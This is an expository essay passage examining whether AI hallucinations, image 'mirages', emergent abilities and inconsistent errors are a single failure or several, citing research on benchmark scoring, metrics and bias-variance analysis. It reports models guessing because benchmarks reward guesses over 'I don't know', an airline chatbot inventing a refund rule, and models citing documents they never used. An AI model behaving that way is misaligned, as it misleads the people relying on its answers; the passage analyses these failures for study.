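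Kalai and colleagues argue that errors are inevitable only for models before post-training. A program with a database of answers and a calculator, which replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never make an error. They attribute the false answers that remain after post-training largely to how benchmarks are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

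The theory covers many kinds of error, but saying they all have one cause is an overstatement. Birthdays are hard because they follow no pattern. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, can fail even when the pattern is obvious. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it can't use "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because that word is too far back. If "he" and "she" are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues also list falsehoods in the training text, questions unlike those in training, and problems too hard for any computer. The theorem shows that all of these lead to mistakes on the quiz, but it doesn't identify a mechanism they share.

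Even if two failures share a cause, they may differ in kind, since dust can both stop a smoke alarm from sounding and set off a false alarm. The theorem also classifies every plausible output as either valid or an error and sets a lower bound on errors, so a true answer that the model didn't take from the document it cites counts as valid. Kalai and colleagues note that their bound still holds if "hallucination" means output not grounded in the training data, because a false statement can't be grounded in entirely true text. But the bound then counts only the ungrounded outputs that are false.

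If their explanation of why guessing survives also applies to the disputed failures, then models describe missing images because tests reward guessing, and teaching models to decline should reduce mirages as well as wrong dates. But in the training experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, practice at refusing unanswerable questions about real images did little to stop a model from describing unsuitable images, which counts against a simple version of this explanation.

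### Sudden failures and all-or-nothing marking

A failure can look new because of how researchers mark it. This argument began with abilities. In 2022, researchers reported that some skills, such as adding four-digit numbers, were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in large ones. They called these skills emergent abilities. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the abruptness often came from the marking. (Their "mirage" has nothing to do with missing images.)

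In a 20-step task where an answer counts only if every step is right, the probability of success is p²⁰ if each step succeeds independently with probability p.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

Accuracy per step rises by nine percentage points, while success on the whole task rises by 70. At 70% per step, the model would succeed about once in 1,250 attempts, so a test with 100 questions would probably show no ability. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that steps don't fail independently, but their results matched this pattern. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the arithmetic of the GPT-3 models improved steadily with size. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had claimed on one large benchmark appeared under two all-or-nothing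 metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues also created a "sudden" ability in small image-processing networks by counting only the images that a network reproduced to within a fixed tolerance.

The same arithmetic applies to failures. Suppose a model writes reports with 20 claims each, and the error rate per claim rises from 1% to 10%. The share of flawless reports then falls from 82% to 12%. A reader who relies only on flawless reports might think the model had started failing in a new way, even though each claim had only become somewhat less reliable.

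Schaeffer and colleagues did not say that real emergence was impossible, and later work found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reported a tipping point in the probability that models gave to the correct choice, which is a continuous measure. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that results from different training runs formed two clusters even under a continuous score. However, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-evaluation of two collections of models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, that found no classic sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. These findings are compatible because averaging over many models and questions can smooth out jumps that happen at different points.

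The best evidence of a real jump comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They followed small models of 14 to 410 million parameters through training, with ten random starting points for each size. When the task was to repeat a sequence, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. Some small models never made it. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

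That is causal evidence of a change inside the model. However, the saved versions were mostly 1,000 training steps apart, so a fast, smooth rise could have looked like a sudden jump. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) found something similar for grammar. Models came to prefer grammatical sentences at different points in training for different rules, while the overall training loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) fell smoothly. This preference showed up on a continuous measure as well as on accuracy.

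Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. They say it is still an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump persists with a different metric, different groups of questions and different prompts, and searching for the mechanism behind it.

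Claims about new failures need the same checks. Mirage rates, for example, depend on a judge's yes-or-no verdict. Researchers could instead use a continuous measure, such as how far the probability of an answer shifts when they remove the image. But the main argument for a difference in kind relies on answers that are true and still failures, not on failures appearing suddenly, and a finer scale doesn't make those answers false.

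### From a clear photograph to no photograph

The sceptic argues that inventing a number plate is only extreme misreading, because there is no point at which one becomes the other. If a photograph of a car with a legible plate is blurred slightly, a model may read a B as an 8. If it is blurred further, the model gets most of the characters wrong. With enough blur the photograph becomes a grey rectangle, and a model that still reads out a plate is describing a blank image.

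If the cases are arranged in a series, from a clear image to a blurred one, a wrong one, a blank one and none at all, not every step is a matter of degree. Blurring leads gradually to a blank image, but a wrong image can be perfectly sharp and full of information about something else. A model given no image receives no image data, not even grey, so removing the image isn't the last stage of blurring. Models' behaviour doesn't follow this order either. The training devised by Ahmed and colleagues almost eliminated mirages on black images but left many on wrong scans of the right type.

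If researchers tested many levels of blur and the share of invented plates rose smoothly, they would have shown that no particular level marks the start of a new failure. The two ends could still differ in kind, just as a heap differs from a grain of sand even though there is no sharp border between them.

A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes. Perhaps the model reads each plate properly up to some level of blur and then switches to inventing one, and that level differs between photographs. Over 100 photographs, the share of invented plates would rise gradually as blur increased, even though the switch was sudden in each photograph.

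A mechanism can also change gradually while behaviour changes suddenly. Barez and colleagues describe grokking, in which a small network learns a task such as adding two numbers and finding the remainder after division. It soon gets its practice sums right but does little better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly gets those right too. Measurements inside such networks show the general method forming gradually during the long period before the jump. So neither a smooth curve nor a sudden jump in behaviour shows whether the mechanism changed smoothly or suddenly.

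A better experiment would track two quantities along the series: how often the model is wrong, and how much its answer depends on the photograph. To measure dependence, researchers could edit the photograph and see whether the answer changed. They would also need some questions with easily guessed answers, such as the colour of a stop sign. The results might look like this:

| Invented figures | Plate read wrongly | Colour of stop sign wrong | Colour answer changes if researchers recolour the sign blue |
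|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph | 1% | 0% | 98% |
| Slightly blurred | 30% | 0% | 80% |
| Heavily blurred | 95% | 0% | 15% |
| Uniform grey | 100% | 0% | 0% |

On the plate, errors rise as the photograph becomes useless, so error and missing grounding are easy to confuse. On the stop sign, the model depends less and less on the photograph but never makes a mistake, because "red" is almost always right. Its grounding changes continuously while the amount of error stays the same. Miah and colleagues tested right, wrong and black images and nothing in between, so their results can't show whether real models behave like this.

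### One definition for all failures

The sceptic can also offer a definition that covers every case, such as the one in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025). The paper uses category theory, a branch of mathematics, but its definition needs only sets. For a person with a question h, let P_human(h) be the statements that an ideally careful person could draw from reliable sources, and let P_AI(h) be the statements that a reader takes from the model's output. The model hallucinates if P_AI(h) contains any statement that is not in P_human(h).

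Their example is a question about the main inputs of photosynthesis, which are light, carbon dioxide and water. A model passes if it answers "light and carbon dioxide", though that answer is incomplete, but it fails if it adds "soil".

Floridi and colleagues apply the definition to two real incidents. Air Canada's chatbot invented a false refund rule. A customer-service chatbot at the payments company Klarna correctly answered a request for Python code, but nothing in Klarna's support material covered programming. They call these the same structural failure because each chatbot went beyond the sources it was supposed to rely on.

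This doesn't help someone who thinks that all failures are factual errors, because the Klarna answer contained none. Floridi and colleagues explicitly treat a hallucination as an unwarranted statement, which may happen to be true. A false statement can also count as warranted if the reliable sources contain the same falsehood. Their definition therefore covers both incidents because it doesn't depend on whether a statement is false. Under the scheme of Kalai and colleagues, correct Python code would naturally count as valid. The two unifying accounts therefore classify many of the disputed cases differently.

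The definition also leaves out some of the disputed failures. A refusal to answer always passes because it contains no statements. A sales report that never mentions the missing file for 2024 also passes. "The capital of Germany is Berlin" passes even with a citation to a document the model never used, because the definition covers what the model states, not how it arrived at the statement.

Whether such a definition explains anything depends on what people can work out from it. An online shop might define a failed order as any delivery that differs from what the customer bought. That covers both a lost parcel and a blue jumper sent instead of a red one, which is what the refunds department needs, but the warehouse manager can't work out from it how to prevent either.

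Floridi and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their mathematics only restates familiar ideas. They reply that exact definitions can resolve disputes caused by loose wording. They also derive that if people in different situations would type the same prompt, a model is safe only if it sticks to statements that the sources support in all of those situations. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" might concern the country or the American state. Neither Tbilisi nor Atlanta is right for both, so the model should ask which one the user means.

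The definition mostly gives hallucinations a new label, though, and does little to show that they form a single kind. Floridi and colleagues say that their framework deliberately combines different sources of failure, such as biased data, ambiguous prompts and random sampling, into one relation. They suggest a probabilistic version that would separate the sources and measure how much each contributes. They also cite surveys which found that hallucinations have several subtypes, with different detection methods and remedies, and they take this as support for a single structural failure. On Boyd's account of kinds, this finding is evidence against a single kind, since what researchers learn about one subtype apparently doesn't carry over to the others.

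### Errors that stop and errors that become rare

If only the amount of error matters, two systems with the same long-run error rate should be equally good. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to prove that they need not be.

The model is a game in which an opponent secretly picks a language, meaning any infinite set of strings, from a collection that both players know. The opponent then reveals the language's strings one at a time, without repeats. After each one, a program has to name another string in the language that the opponent hasn't yet revealed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that if the collection is countable, meaning its languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some program makes only finitely many errors.

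Panigrahi and colleagues constructed a collection of languages for which no program can do this, although a program can bring its error rate down to zero. They used a tree that branches in two at every level. The top point holds one string, each point on the second level holds two, each point on the third holds three, and so on. Each language consists of all the strings along one endless path down the tree.

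When the opponent reveals a string, every other string at the same point must belong to the language too, so the program can safely name one of those. It has to guess where the path goes next only when the opponent has just revealed the last string at a point, and the opponent can always take a branch that makes the guess wrong. Using up 100 points takes at least 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps, so the program makes at most 100 errors in 5,050 steps, or 2%. In 500,500 steps it makes at most 1,000, or 0.2%. The error rate falls towards zero, but the program never stops making errors.

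Both sides can use this result. A program that eventually stops making errors and one that never stops can both have a long-run error rate of zero. Whether the errors ever stop is a yes-or-no question, and the answer affects which languages a program can generate. But every error is of the same kind, a failure to name a new string of the language, so the theorem distinguishes only patterns of error. Panigrahi and colleagues also prove that degrees matter, since for every error rate above zero there is a collection that some program can generate at that rate but no program can generate at a lower one.

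The theorem doesn't apply directly to chatbots. It requires an uncountable collection of languages, but computer programs can define only countably many. Also, every real chatbot produces a finite record, which is compatible with either pattern.

A more practical point in the same paper is that an error rate counts every output, including repeats. Suppose a program produces 100 outputs, of which 95 are the same true sentence and five are different false ones. Its error rate is 5%, but five of its six distinct sentences are false.

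### Systematic and inconsistent error

An error rate can also combine two patterns that respond to different remedies. One kitchen scale always reads 50 grams too heavy. Another is right on average, but its readings scatter widely. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these patterns in language models with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the truth, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if all its error comes from variance.

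Total error can fall while incoherence rises. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 1, giving a total error of 10 and an incoherence of 10%. A larger model with a squared bias of 1 and the same variance has a total error of 2, but its incoherence is 50%.

Hägele and colleagues usually put each question to a model at least 30 times. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The models' errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent but about equally accurate. Allowing more reasoning made most of the models slightly less incoherent, so length alone may not be the cause.

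Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy.

Averaging several answers reduces only the variance. In a test with o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias didn't change. For the larger model in the example above, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 1 to 0.1 and leave the squared bias at 1.

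If a failure can occur in true answers, that is much stronger evidence that it is a new kind of failure than if it has its own remedy or its own trend as models grow. Systematic and inconsistent errors differ in both remedy and trend, but they add up to the total error, so both disappear when the total is zero. Missing grounding can remain even then, because a model can be right every time and still ignore the document.

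### A test both sides could accept

If a disputed failure is only more factual error, as the sceptic claims, a model's overall error rate should predict how often the failure occurs. Researchers could check this without first agreeing on a definition.

For mirages, researchers could measure 40 models' error rates on questions with the right images, and their mirage rates on the same questions without the images. They would fit a curve to 30 of the models and use it to predict the mirage rates of the other ten from their error rates. Suppose the curve predicts a mirage rate of 30% for one model, but its actual rate is 55%. With 1,000 questions, chance would normally account for a difference of about three points, so most of the gap needs another explanation. Testing the model on new questions would show whether the gap persists.

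*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for sudden abilities, which is to fit a smooth curve to the models below the threshold, use it to predict the size at which the ability will appear, and compare the prediction with the observed jump. This is useful in a dispute because both sides can agree on the questions, the form of the curve and the acceptable gap between prediction and observation before anyone sees the results.

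A fair test shouldn't require the curve to be a straight line, since the 20-step example shows that a small change in one rate can produce a large change in another. The prediction should include systematic error, inconsistent error and each model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know an answer as separate factors. If the gaps vanished once guessing was included, mirages would look like ordinary guessing about images.

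But a good prediction wouldn't prove that the two failures are the same, since mirages and factual errors could decrease together because developers with more money work on both. The 40 models should therefore come from many developers, and some should have been trained to reduce only one of the two failures.

The experiment by Ahmed and colleagues gives a small sample of such data. Of their three retrained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the one that made the most errors with the right images had by far the fewest mirages, so overall error predicts their mirage rates very badly. But they trained the versions on deliberately different examples, so the results show that the two rates don't have to rise together, without showing how closely they track each other in the models people use.
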